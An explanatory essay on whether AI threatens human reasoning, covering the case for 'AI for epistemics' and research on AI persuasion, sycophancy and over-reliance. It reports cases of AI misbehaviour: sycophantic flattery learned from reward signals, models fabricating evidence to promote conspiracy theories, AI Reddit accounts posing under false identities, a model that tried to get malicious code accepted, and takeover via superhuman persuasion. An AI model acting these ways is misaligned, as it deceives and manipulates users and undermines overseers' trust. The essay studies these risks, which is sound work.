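# AI as a threat to human reasoning, and what it means for work on AI for epistemics

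## The case for AI that improves reasoning, and four views of the threat

Researchers who study the arrival of very capable AI use the word "epistemics" to mean how people and institutions work out what is true and what to do. Examples include a voter checking a rumour and a ministry weighing two forecasts. AI for epistemics is work to make AI systems and AI-based tools improve people's reasoning and beliefs. Part of it concerns the AI models and whether they answer honestly, and the rest concerns the products and institutions around them.

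Some supporters of AI for epistemics make the priority case, the argument that this work deserves unusual effort now because early choices may lock in how well people reason during the transition to advanced AI.

The opposing concern is that AI will make human reasoning worse, in several distinct ways. Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs or actions through communication, whether the reasons given are good or bad. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users more than the evidence supports. Over-reliance means trusting AI output more than its accuracy warrants, or handing over thinking until one's own skill declines. Homogenization is a fall in the variety of ideas, views or styles among people who use similar AI systems. Gradual disempowerment is the broader thesis that humans could lose influence over society step by step, without a sudden takeover, as AI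 replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. All of these are relevant to whether work on AI for epistemics should be a priority, but it is not obvious whether they strengthen or weaken the case for it.

### The priority case

Lukas Finnveden's *Project ideas* (2024) makes the case for AI that improves reasoning, assuming that transformative AI arrives within about ten years. It starts from the premise that AI will change how people form beliefs, for better and for worse. Developers might build systems that report the truth more dependably than people do, so that a busy official could hand over a difficult investigation without worrying about the investigator's motives. Thorough investigations would also become cheap. And because experimenters can control what a model has seen, they can withhold the answers to some questions and test whether a method of reasoning finds them.

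Among the harms, Finnveden expects AI to become significantly better than humans at persuasion. People may also ask their AI assistants to shield them from views they now find reprehensible, some of which may be correct, and so lose the ability to change their minds. A less familiar worry is that people may lose an incentive to hold accurate beliefs. Until now, people and groups have needed fairly accurate beliefs to gain and keep influence. If they can hand every decision to AI, their own beliefs can deteriorate without reducing their power.

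One reason to wait is that later AI systems would presumably do this work better. Finnveden replies that nobody knows whether AI will become good at analysing the problems it creates before or after it creates them. The leading example is misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, seizing power. Hardly anyone wants that, so Finnveden thinks most of the risk comes from people underestimating a danger that turns out to be real. Finnveden gives a rough estimate in a later and longer essay, *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), from Forethought, a research organization that studies how society might handle advanced AI. If people came to hold well-calibrated beliefs about AI takeover, Finnveden's estimate of its probability would more than halve. This is a personal judgement, and other researchers could reasonably expect a much smaller reduction. Still, it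 shows how much the case for prioritising this work depends on accurate beliefs reaching decision-makers in time.

The last step is that early conditions may persist. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* (2026) rests mainly on this point. People with good information and tools can recognize what helps their reasoning and so improve it further, while those with a badly distorted picture of the world have trouble telling better sources from worse ones. AI adds two more feedback loops. Text that models generate becomes training data for later models, so errors (and accuracy) can carry over. Early systems also shape what users expect, and therefore what kind of AI behaviour will sell.

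Finnveden adds two mechanisms that are more political than technological. First, trust takes years to earn, so an institution that people will need to rely on in a crisis has to start building its record well beforehand. Second, nobody yet knows which side AI-based methods will favour in many controversies, so opposing camps might now agree to give these methods some weight. Once the methods have produced answers, the losing camp has a reason to call them unreliable.

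What would the work produce? Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* describes several possible tools, of which three give a fair idea of the range:

- Provenance tracing would let anyone who meets a claim or a figure call up where it came from and how robust it is. A reader might find, for instance, that a statistic repeated in twenty articles goes back to a single small survey.
- Reliability tracking would show how a given politician, company or commentator's past statements on a topic have held up, with a warning attached to bad records.
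- Epistemic virtue evals would test AI systems for bias, sycophancy and manipulation, so that users could choose a system on those grounds and developers would feel some pressure to do well.

In an essay for Forethought, Finnveden discusses what an independent evaluator of AI honesty could measure. The evaluator could count the share of a system's statements that are clearly false, look for contradictions between what it tells different audiences, or test whether people answer questions about a topic better or worse after discussing related matters with it. The last test is the most demanding and probably the most useful, because it could expose a system that misleads people through selection and emphasis while saying only true things.

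### How far good and bad conditions reinforce themselves

If societies tend to return to their usual level of good sense, early work on epistemics brings only a temporary gain, and the case for prioritizing it is much weaker. The evidence that they don't return to it is mostly historical. Forethought points to the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment as periods when better reasoning led to further improvements in reasoning, and to cults, which often move members into communal housing and cut them off from skeptical relatives. These examples show that self-reinforcement happens, but not how common it is, because nobody has compared them with the promising starts that fizzled out or the propaganda that people stopped believing. Finnveden, writing for Forethought, concedes that the argument for lasting effects is less solid than the argument that epistemics matter.

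Forethought also discusses two forces that work in the opposite direction, effort and adaptation. Keeping a population deceived takes willing accomplices, and greater distortions of the truth can provoke more opposition. Keeping standards high also takes effort, which people have little incentive to make while things are going well. People also adapt. Deceivers become subtler when detection improves, and people invent new ways of checking when sources lose credibility.

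Forethought expects AI to weaken both brakes, because automated labour can replace reluctant accomplices and because people and institutions adapt at human speed while AI changes their surroundings much faster. The second reason is weaker than the first, since those who check claims will also have AI, and automated fact-checking isn't limited to human speed. Adoption is slow, though, because employers, courts, schools and regulators have to decide to use the new methods.

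Neither spiral can continue forever. Complexity and uncertainty limit how well people can understand the world, though Forethought would be surprised if humanity had already reached that limit. There is also a limit to how far understanding can decline, because "people aren't infinitely suggestible" and because reality, or news from another country, tends to challenge false beliefs. AI could let the decline go further by shielding people from these outside checks. Forethought hasn't studied the question deeply, but says runaway decline may be more likely than runaway improvement. Closed AI-filtered bubbles could spread through a workforce before any employer or government responded. In Forethought's sketch, improvement depends on the technology happening to make provenance hard to fake.

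A separate doubt is whether the work will last. In 2024 Finnveden expected many short-run improvements in AI's epistemic abilities to stop mattering after a couple of years, either because more computing power would make them redundant or because companies with more money would do the same thing better. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* goes further, arguing that as AI systems do more of the research and development, anyone with a large computing budget will be able to build strong tools quickly, and the scarce things will be deserved trust and ways to tell whether a tool tracks the truth when its answers are hard to check. On that reasoning, the case for giving this work priority supports work on reputations, data and evaluation methods more strongly than it supports writing software that a later model could produce quickly.

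### Four views of the threat

**The threat strengthens the case.** This is Forethought's position. In the bad future it describes, persuasive but low-quality AI content is everywhere, people withdraw into AI-mediated bubbles, and companies and states with plenty of computing power distract the public from anything inconvenient. If the world is heading there, steering away from it is worth more than improving a tolerable status quo. The danger would remain even if people chose not to build the tools, because powerful actors have long tried to distort what others believe, and some of the damage can happen without anyone intending it. For example, a company might train a model partly on its own profits without thinking about the bias that results.

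The argument that a growing threat makes this work more valuable assumes that the work won't become much less effective as the threat grows.

**The threat undermines the case.** The most developed version of this view comes from Wei Dai, a computer engineer with a long record in cryptography and AI safety, in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. Dai argues that AI training needs either huge amounts of data or fast, cheap feedback. Mathematics and coding supply these, but philosophy and long-range strategy, which people would most need in order to handle advanced AI wisely, do not. Manipulation also provides fast feedback, because a developer can measure at once whether a listener has been persuaded. So AI may speed up the production of new technology and plausible arguments while the ability to judge them lags behind. Dai also suggests that AI could slow philosophy and strategy in absolute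 terms, by convincing people of bad ideas faster than it contributes good ones. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, an interview with Dai, discusses whether such a lag is inevitable.

A comment on Forethought's article on the forum LessWrong, apparently by Dai, suggests a way for anyone to test the objection. They can pick a paper in a field they don't know, ask an AI to think hard about whether the paper's conclusions are reasonable, and judge whether the answer is trustworthy. The commenter found that it wasn't, and saw hardly any improvement over a period in which AI got much better at mathematics and coding.

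The reply there was that language models lag in metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, and that several lines of research could close the gap. *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* argues at length that models would make fewer errors and flatter users less if they caught their own mistakes, as people often do. This answers only part of the objection, because if training rewards pleasing answers, a model may be able to work out the right answer and still give the pleasing one.

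Dai raised a related question in a comment on *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion*, a LessWrong post in favour of honest AI advisers. Can AI reason well in fields with little data without becoming more capable across the board, and so more dangerous? The author agreed that this would not happen by default but still proposed pursuing it, which would take a change in how AI learns, a large investment in examples of good judgement, or outside structures that draw better reasoning from uneven models.

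Finnveden had described much the same imbalance in a 2024 essay for Forethought, which contrasts "understanding" (forecasting, policy, philosophy) with "building" (coding, biotechnology, robots). Finnveden argued that building usually has better feedback and less political bias to correct for, so people should deliberately advance understanding. Finnveden and Dai disagree less about the facts than about whether a deliberate push can achieve much. Dai has also noted a reason to doubt the pessimistic view. The need for experiments may slow science, whereas philosophy and strategy do not have to wait for laboratory results, so AI might speed them up more.

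Others worry that a tool good enough to win people's trust can do damage because of that trust. Forethought names two dangers as the largest. Epistemic misalignment occurs when a powerful tool steers people's thinking away from the truth without their noticing, typically because no ground truth exists to train it against. Trust lock-in occurs when a mediocre or slanted tool wins early users and then keeps recommending itself. Forethought also lists dependence as a concern, since people who rely on AI may lose the habit of critical reasoning and so fail to notice when a tool has gone wrong. Ozzie Gooen's speculative *A sketch of AI-driven epistemic lock-in* (2025) adds that AI could help people with false beliefs defend them indefinitely. A reader's comment under Forethought's article describes how an attack using fakes could succeed without deceiving anyone. After seeing enough convincing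 fakes, people correctly conclude that they cannot tell what is real, so they stop checking and fall back on group loyalty.

In response to concerns about lock-in, Forethought argues that some tool will get the first-mover advantage anyway, and that it would be worse if the people with those concerns stood aside. It also wants tools that outsiders can audit. This response is persuasive for forecasting, where predictions can eventually be checked against events, but much weaker for conceptual research, where, as Forethought itself says, training that rewards what people find helpful could easily produce persuasiveness instead of truth.

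**The threat redirects the effort.** A person could accept that AI endangers human reasoning and still think that tools are the wrong response. Dai, again the clearest holder of this view, would prefer to pause AI development now and use the time to work on metaphilosophy (the study of how philosophical questions get settled) and to make later AI systems competent in it. An opponent in the same discussion thought a pause would do far more good, plausibly ten times more, once AI could help with the research. Dai replied that the world could pause more than once, and that an early pause would set a precedent and make later AI more useful in the fields that matter.

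In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a critic answering Dai called it "wildly unlikely" that any achievable pause would be long enough to solve these problems. Dai thinks that if no pause comes, good strategic advice from AI would help a lot, a position close to the supporters' programme. Better tools could also help bring about a slowdown. *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion* argues that trustworthy AI advisers would recognize an uncontrolled intelligence explosion (AI rapidly building ever more capable AI) as dangerous and advise against it.

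The other alternative to building tools is to protect human thinking directly. Supporters of building tools include this in their own plans. Finnveden lists legislation against AI persuasion among the projects, alongside tool-building, and the two overlap. People have to choose between them only if money or talent is short.

**The threat is overstated.** People have long lived with advertising, propaganda and others who are confidently wrong, and they are harder to persuade than alarmed observers think. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has made a similar argument about human gullibility in general, and in 2023 he, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay called fears about generative AI and misinformation overblown. Forethought's remarks about the floor also support this view, as does an early test, cited by Finnveden in 2024, in which AI models seemed significantly better at persuading people of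 true things than of false ones, though models have changed a great deal since.

If this view is right, it rules out both the critics' claim that degraded reasoning will overwhelm the tools and the supporters' claim that disaster is likely without them, but the positive argument for the tools still holds. Finnveden thinks political and self-serving pressures already keep people's beliefs much less accurate than they could be, and tools that made claims easy to check would be worth having even if AI never deceived anyone.

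### A worked example

The numbers below are invented and only show how the views relate. If a good outcome is better than a bad one by 100 units of value, and some piece of work raises the chance of the good outcome by 5 percentage points, the work is worth 0.05 × 100 = 5 units. Now suppose the threat makes the bad outcome worse.

| Situation | Gap between outcomes | Points the work adds | Value of the work |
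|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Serious threat, work as effective as before | 150 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Serious threat, work less effective | 150 | 2 | 3 |
| Slight threat | 105 | 5 | 5.25 |

With the gap at 150, the work is worth more than its original 5 units only if it adds more than 5 ÷ 150, or about 3.3 percentage points. Above that figure the threat strengthens the case for the work, and below it weakens the case, although work worth 3 units may still be worth doing. Whether to redirect the effort depends on the alternatives. If spending the same money on slowing AI would add 4 points, it would yield 6 units, which is more than 3 but less than 7.5.

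"A worse default" may mean that the bad outcome would be more harmful or that it is more likely. In this calculation, greater harm raises the value of the work because it widens the gap between the good and bad outcomes. Greater likelihood alone doesn't raise that value, unless it also changes how many percentage points the work can add to the chance of a good outcome.

The 2 points in the table could describe a tool with large effects that might backfire. Suppose it has a 70% chance of adding 5 points and a 30% chance of removing 5, perhaps because people come to trust it and it misleads them. On average it adds 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points. To exceed the 3.3-point mark, its chance of backfiring would have to be below about one in six. If that chance is above one half, the tool does harm on average, and a wider gap between outcomes makes the harm larger.

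## Persuasion in experiments and in the world

AI persuasion would harm human reasoning most if it could change people's beliefs whether or not its claims were true, and could do so outside experiments. Researchers now have fairly good evidence on the first point. The second is harder to study, and the few real-world results so far suggest much smaller effects than experiments do.

### How AI overtook expert persuaders

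In 2024 AI was about as persuasive as amateur writers. Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024) compared arguments of about 250 words by human writers and several of the company's Claude models. The arguments supported 56 claims on issues where few people have settled views, such as ethical rules for space exploration. The 3,832 participants rated their agreement with a claim on a 7-point scale before and after reading an argument for it. Claude 3 Opus, the newest model, did not differ significantly from the human writers in persuasiveness. The researchers tried four prompts, and the one that allowed the model to invent facts and sources produced the most persuasive arguments.

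Anthropic acknowledged the study's limits. Participants read a single message instead of having a conversation, the human writers weren't experts in persuasion, and some participants may have reported a bigger change of mind than they felt because they thought the researchers wanted one. Anthropic also didn't measure whether the changes lasted or affected what people did.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in the UK talk with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues, and measured how far their agreement moved on a 0 to 100 scale. Talking with a model shifted people's views 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message from it.

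Model size mattered less than many people had feared. The team estimated that training with ten times more computing power would add about 1.6 percentage points to the persuasive effect. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because of their post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. Tailoring arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points, whereas telling the model to focus on facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. The team also trained a model to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would shift the listener most. With that help, an open model small enough to run on a laptop was at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A company's safeguards on its own models therefore can't stop other people from using AI that is this persuasive.

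Changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When researchers instructed a 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. It is less clear whether the false claims made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told another model to fabricate information, it was no more persuasive, which seems to contradict Anthropic's result. But the share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test.

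*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. In three of its four experiments, participants gave their view on one of 10 UK policy positions before and after a text conversation with a human or an AI, which typically lasted about 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

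The strongest human group was 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still beat them by 4.6 percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
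| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Coaching barely helped the debaters. Forty-three of them came back and spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by 1.0 point, which could be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and length.

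The likely explanation is the number of checkable claims. The AI made about 37 in a normal conversation and about 12 when the researchers held it back. Across the 13 conditions in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Participants hardly noticed inaccuracy. The correlation between a persuader's share of inaccurate claims and the participant's sense that the persuader had lied was only 0.05. People can't check what they hear in a fast conversation, so a tool that checked claims for them in real time would address this weakness.

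In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children competed with AI to get participants to donate some of a £1 bonus. Relative to a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. (The first version of the paper put the ratio at nearly three.) These are tiny sums, and giving away part of an unexpected pound isn't much like changing a vote or a monthly budget. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which reports earlier experiments by some of the same researchers, shows that AI can get people to sign petitions and donate, but that its effects on what people think can be unrelated to its effects on what they do.

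In September 2026 Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen by about 85%, from 12.9 to 1.9 pp. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, too small to detect, and the effect on donations was no longer measurable. It is striking that one short chat still had any effect after so long. The team didn't test whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

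### Whether truth has an advantage

If accurate arguments were more convincing than inaccurate ones, stronger persuasion would improve people's beliefs on the whole, because the side with the better case would gain most from it. The early test that Finnveden cited in 2024 suggested that accurate arguments are more convincing. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with an AI model instructed to argue either for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false.

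On average, arguing for the truth was no more persuasive than arguing against it. The standard version of GPT-4o raised belief in the theory by 11.9 points out of 100 when it argued for it and lowered belief by 12.9 when it argued against it, a difference well within chance. A version without safeguards gave similar results, because the standard version had misled people just as readily. Participants also thought that the AI promoting the theory had better arguments and was less adversarial. But large changes of mind were more common among people who heard the case against their theory. In the first experiment, 16% of them moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

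When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, its average effect when promoting conspiracy theories fell to 4.6 points, while its average effect when debunking them stayed at about 11. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of cases in which the model failed to argue for the theory as instructed, often because it began by setting out the facts and ended up arguing against it.

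When it did comply, it kept 64% of its earlier effect by selecting true statements that pointed to a false conclusion. Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them (*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, 2026). Misleading people with true statements is manipulation by this standard, but it looks like persuasion, and a fact-checker who checks each claim separately will find little wrong. Finnveden's proposed test of what people understand after a conversation would be more likely to detect it.

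Costello and colleagues then tested newer models, this time allowing them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the conspiracy theories by between 16 and 23 points. GPT-5.2 lowered it by 14, because it mostly refused or argued against the theory. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists this kind of use, though most of them hadn't. This is good evidence for publicly testing models for manipulation, which is one part of the supporters' programme, but such tests would do nothing about a propagandist who trains an open model to manipulate people.

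Two other results are more encouraging. In the last experiment, participants also wrote mock social media posts about their theory. Hearing the case against it reduced the share who would post in its favour by 24 points, while hearing the case for it raised that share by at most 9 points, which was not statistically significant. People seem to be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they believe. Corrections also left participants less convinced of the theory than they had been at the start. However, the correction came immediately after the deception and from the people who had arranged it, which rarely happens outside experiments. And since all the participants began undecided, the results don't show how easily AI could change the views of committed believers or firm skeptics.

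### The gap between the laboratory and the world

Some experiments have come closer to real politics. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had voters talk for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured one of the candidates. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris on a preference scale, and Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Trump. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on this work, gives less than one percentage point as a realistic estimate of political advertising's effect on vote choice. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a shift in preference is not the same as a change of vote. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots and advertising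 within their own experiments, which involved 19,145 people, and found that AI models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

All of these participants had agreed to take part and give the chatbot their attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, looked at what happens when people just use a chatbot in the ordinary way. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

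- a chatbot that covertly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up
- an unmodified chatbot
- an unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. On the study's finer scale of attitudes, the conversation's effect was about ten times as large. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an open debate.

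This is the best evidence so far that the laboratory results don't carry over directly. But the experiment covered one policy and eight weeks, and the chatbot discussed the subject only when the user raised it. It may have had little effect because people resisted its arguments or because they seldom talked to it about economic policy. If the second explanation is right, a chatbot that introduces topics itself might have a larger effect. Even a small effect could decide a close vote. If half of all voters used a slanted chatbot and it moved them by 1 point, the overall result would shift by half a point.

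*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch 2026), written for Forethought, places AI's overall persuasive ability somewhere between that of an average person and that of an average professional. Linch accepts the laboratory findings but gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved in practice. Linch also describes an important exception, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), in which University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with their opinions. The AI accounts did better than about 98% of the forum's users at changing minds. They also used false identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Linch considers the study unethical but more realistic for that reason, since people who want to manipulate the public won't follow research ethics either. Still, the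 forum's members had asked to hear opposing arguments, so the AI didn't have to win their attention.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Karthik Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the main obstacle to AI persuasion is winning attention. It looks for signs of AI influence in the 2026 US midterm elections and finds almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign that sent chatbot messages to voters got replies from 1.7% of them. In OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations, none of the five operations reached a real audience.

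The reply rate is the most informative of these figures. If everyone who replied moved by the full 12.9 points that AI achieved in the laboratory, the average effect across all voters contacted would be 0.017 × 12.9, or about 0.2 points. If they moved by only the 1.9 points that remained months later, it would be about 0.03 points.

Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. An advertisement is a one-way message, so the spending is little evidence about conversation, the format in which AI does best. Many things affect an election, and a four-point polling error could easily hide a one-point effect from AI. The influence operations that a company catches and reports are probably the clumsier ones, and those in the first report used models that are now old.

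Persuasion can also work by convincing a single person, and election results would not reveal this kind of influence. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), an overview from the UK government's AI Security Institute, mentions state-linked groups that use AI to build false identities and get hired by Western companies. It also describes a model that, during testing, tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Linch's later essay, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), argues that AI's persuasive ability is within the human range today but could soon go well beyond it, and that this could be a key step in an AI takeover.

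So the view that the threat is overstated describes mass political persuasion in 2026 fairly well, but it is much less reliable as a forecast, because nobody has yet measured what happens when people rely on one assistant for years, across many subjects, and come to trust it (perhaps because it flatters them). The shortage of attention is also a problem for supporters of AI for epistemics. A chatbot that debunks conspiracy theories works in the laboratory for much the same reason as one that spreads them, and outside the laboratory both depend on people being willing to talk to them.

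### Disclosure and AI literacy as defences

Telling people that they are dealing with an AI may not protect them from its influence, and could make them easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or in the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a human. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less, and it persuaded them more. Many people assume that an AI's position is fixed, so they see little point in arguing with it, and when they don't argue, they also stop defending their own view.

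Few people care deeply about when to exercise, and they might be harder to persuade about politics or religion. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research on written messages in which labelling the messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive either. People may still have a right to know what they are talking to, whether or not knowing protects them from persuasion.

Teaching people about AI looks more promising. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even a modest intervention gave some protection. One possible reason is that people who know a persuasive message is coming start thinking of counterarguments, as Richard Petty and John Cacioppo found in the 1970s. Tomaino's participants failed to do this when they thought their partner was a machine. A useful warning would therefore need to include more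 than "this is an AI". It could tell people that the system is trying to change their mind, that a long list of facts may include false ones, and that it is worth arguing back.

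## Sycophancy and over-reliance in everyday use

Most people who use a chatbot want help with an email, a tax form or a quarrel, and the company behind it wants satisfied customers. Nobody is trying to change anyone's mind, so warning users about persuasion does little to protect them. Everyday use is so much more common than propaganda that it could do more damage if it makes people's judgement worse. It could also improve their judgement, in which case ordinary chatbots are already achieving some of what supporters of AI for epistemics want.

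### How training produces sycophancy

A language model gets much of its manner from post-training, during which it writes responses to prompts, a reward signal scores them, and developers update the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Part of the score reflects what people like. This part may come from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chat window, or from a preference model, which developers train to predict which response a person would choose. People tend to like agreement, so agreeing earns some reward even when the user is wrong. After many rounds of training, the model agrees more than the evidence supports. The market may add to the effect if users return to whichever assistant pleases them.

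In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

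The testing had the same weakness as the training. A small number of users tried the update before its release and liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy to weigh against the good ratings, so it released the update. Afterwards it began adding such tests to its release process.

How much a model picks up users' taste for agreement depends on its developer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. The model chose among 32 responses to each of 360 prompts that invite an AI to take over the user's judgement, for instance by giving a moral verdict. The responses it chose took over the user's judgement about as often as responses picked at random. This kind of training apparently neither worsens the problem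 much nor corrects it.

### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 AI models with human advisers. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time on 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of statements about deception, illegal acts and other harmful behaviour.

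The most quoted result is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This figure is a gap in percentage points. On general advice questions, for example, the paper reports a difference of 48%, but humans affirmed the person's action in 39% of cases and the models in about 87%, more than twice as often.

Those rates leave out the replies that took no explicit position, which were the majority. An earlier version of the paper, under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives the counts needed to include them. Across all replies, the models explicitly approved in about 25% of cases and humans in 12%. The gap in disapproval is larger, with 19% of human replies explicitly disapproving compared with about 3% of the models' replies. People who ask an AI seem to lose mainly the chance of hearing that they are wrong. But the human replies came from professional columnists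 and popular Reddit comments, which may be blunter than advice from a friend.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI over eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the AI to treat the person's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a 7-point scale than those who talked to the other version. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behaviour. They trusted the AI 8% to 9% more, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher.

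The effects on judgement were larger in the other two experiments, in which participants imagined themselves in a written scenario. In one, the researchers told some participants the advice came from a person and others it came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its agreement swayed them just as much.

The weak point is that no group received neutral advice or no advice, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live conversations, participants' average ratings of how right they had been were about 5.2 with the agreeable AI and 4.2 with the disapproving one. Without a baseline, we can't tell whether this difference came mostly from the agreeable AI raising ratings or from the disapproving one lowering them. The agreeable AI did approve about as often as GPT-4o and GPT-5 when the researchers gave them the same conversations, so that side of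 the comparison is realistic. The researchers also chose ambiguous disputes for the live conversations, so feeling more in the right was not necessarily a mistake.

### Advice about decisions

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave each of 1,500 participants ten of 30 decision problems, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how to divide savings between a safe account and shares, or how much tax someone owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions after talking for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, some after talking with a more sycophantic one, and the rest without a chat.

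The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and its tone was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Yet it moved people away from their initial leanings. Without a chat, the choices of people leaning in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how spread out the choices are). The ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. It also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations on problems with a correct answer. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further in the direction they were leaning.

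Sycophancy still did harm. The more sycophantic chatbot gave considerations that supported the participant's leaning 77% of the time. It narrowed the gap by only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no effect, and it made people more certain of their answers. It also reduced errors less than the ordinary chatbot did, although that difference wasn't always statistically significant.

| | Cheng and colleagues, live conversations | Conlon and Schwardmann |
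|---|---|---|
| Subject | A real quarrel from the participant's life | 30 set problems, many about money |
| Outcome | Feeling in the right, willingness to repair | The final decision |
| Agreeable AI compared with | A disapproving AI | No AI |
| Result | More conviction, less willingness to repair | Movement away from the initial leaning |

Both results can hold because the studies covered different kinds of problem. An AI can give useful information about a tax bill, and this can outweigh the effect of its flattery. In a quarrel, it hears only one side and knows almost nothing else, so it may have little to offer beyond agreement. The agreeable AI in the live conversations raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies. People also have more of their self-image at stake in a quarrel than in a savings problem, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may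 do more harm where identity or ego is involved. In both studies, though, more sycophancy left people closer to their initial views.

The two studies also made different comparisons when measuring what users want, which may be why they seem to disagree. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred an AI that expressed approval of them to one that expressed disapproval. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models from eight companies and found all of them sycophantic, with no clear upward trend since 2024. The market probably keeps assistants agreeable without making them increasingly flattering.

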